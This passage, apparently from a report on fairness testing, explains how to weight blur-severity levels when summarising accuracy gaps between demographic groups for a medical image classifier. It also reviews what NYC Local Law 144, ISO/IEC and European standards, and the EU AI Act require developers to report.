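New York City already requires something similar for software that screens job applicants. Tomar notes that audits published under the city's Local Law 144 must give results by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must state the number of people whose category is unknown. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data.

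### Weighting the levels

A report may also need a single figure for the gap over all levels, and the weight given to each level can change that figure by a factor of six. For example, a clinic using the classifier in the model table might expect 70% of its images to be clean, 15% to be at level 1, 8% at level 2, 4% at level 3, 2% at level 4 and 1% at level 5.

| Summary | Group gap |
|---|---|
| Weighted by expected use | 2.5 points |
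| Equal weights for levels 1 to 5 | 9.8 points |
| Worst level (level 4) | 16 points |

Weighting each level by its expected use lets the clinic estimate total harm. If the clinic saw 10,000 people from each group, about 250 more in group $b$ would get a wrong answer. Level 5 should be included even though people can hardly recognise the images, because the classifier will still give those patients an answer. The weights should come from a sample of the clinic's own images. Since matching real blur to a numbered level is only approximate, the report should include results for several sets of weights. Doubling the share of levels 3 to 5, and reducing the share of clean images to match, would raise the gap from 2.5 to 3.3 points.

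These figures weight the severity levels the same way for both groups. Predicting accuracy in use requires separate weights for each group, to account for differences in how often the groups encounter each level.

The result at the worst level is more useful than an average across levels when nobody knows how often bad images will occur, when they will arrive all at once, or when one mistake can do serious harm. For example, a clinic with a faulty camera might receive level 4 images for a week, and an average over the year would not show how well the classifier worked for that week's patients. The tester should consider only levels where people can still recognise the images, and should account for the bias from picking the worst of several results. An equally weighted average is mainly useful for comparing results with published benchmarks.

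### What standards and laws ask for

Model cards are short documents that developers publish with a model to describe it and the conditions under which they evaluated it. A table of results for each group at each severity level would fit well in a model card, but model cards are only a convention, so developers are not obliged to include one.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover group differences and robustness in separate documents. For biometric systems such as face recognition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024) sets requirements for estimating and reporting differences between demographic groups, including in error rates, and covers statements of statistical uncertainty. In the robustness series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021) is a technical report that gives an overview of ways to assess neural networks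 but sets no requirements. A further part on statistical methods, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), is still a draft.

Bissoto and colleagues write that recent medical guidelines such as TRIPOD+AI stress detailed subgroup analyses, and that regulators expect a device to be safe and effective for everyone it is intended to serve. But they also cite a review which found that fewer than 4% of AI devices approved in the United States provided information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% reported on age groups. Hospitals will therefore rarely find group results for clean images, and even more rarely for blurred ones.

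The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to report both robustness and group performance. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Article 13 adds that the instructions must cover known circumstances that may affect accuracy and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act does not prescribe severity levels or require developers to report how each group's results change under corruption.

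European standards bodies are working out the details, again in separate documents. Under a draft on computer vision, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers must make every metric fully reproducible, and their choice and weighting of metrics should reflect where a system will operate and what its errors could cause. The draft leaves broader robustness assessment to another standard. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German standards body, is the English draft of a European standard on managing bias. Work on a dedicated robustness standard, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, began only in August 2026.

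Neither the Act nor the published summaries of these standards explicitly call for accuracy by group at each severity level. A developer could report group accuracy on clean images in one document and overall accuracy on corrupted images in another. For the classifier in the model table, the first document would show a 1-point gap between groups, and the second would show 77.4% accuracy at level 4 if it pooled all 5,200 images. Neither would show that accuracy for group $b$ had fallen to 62% at that level.
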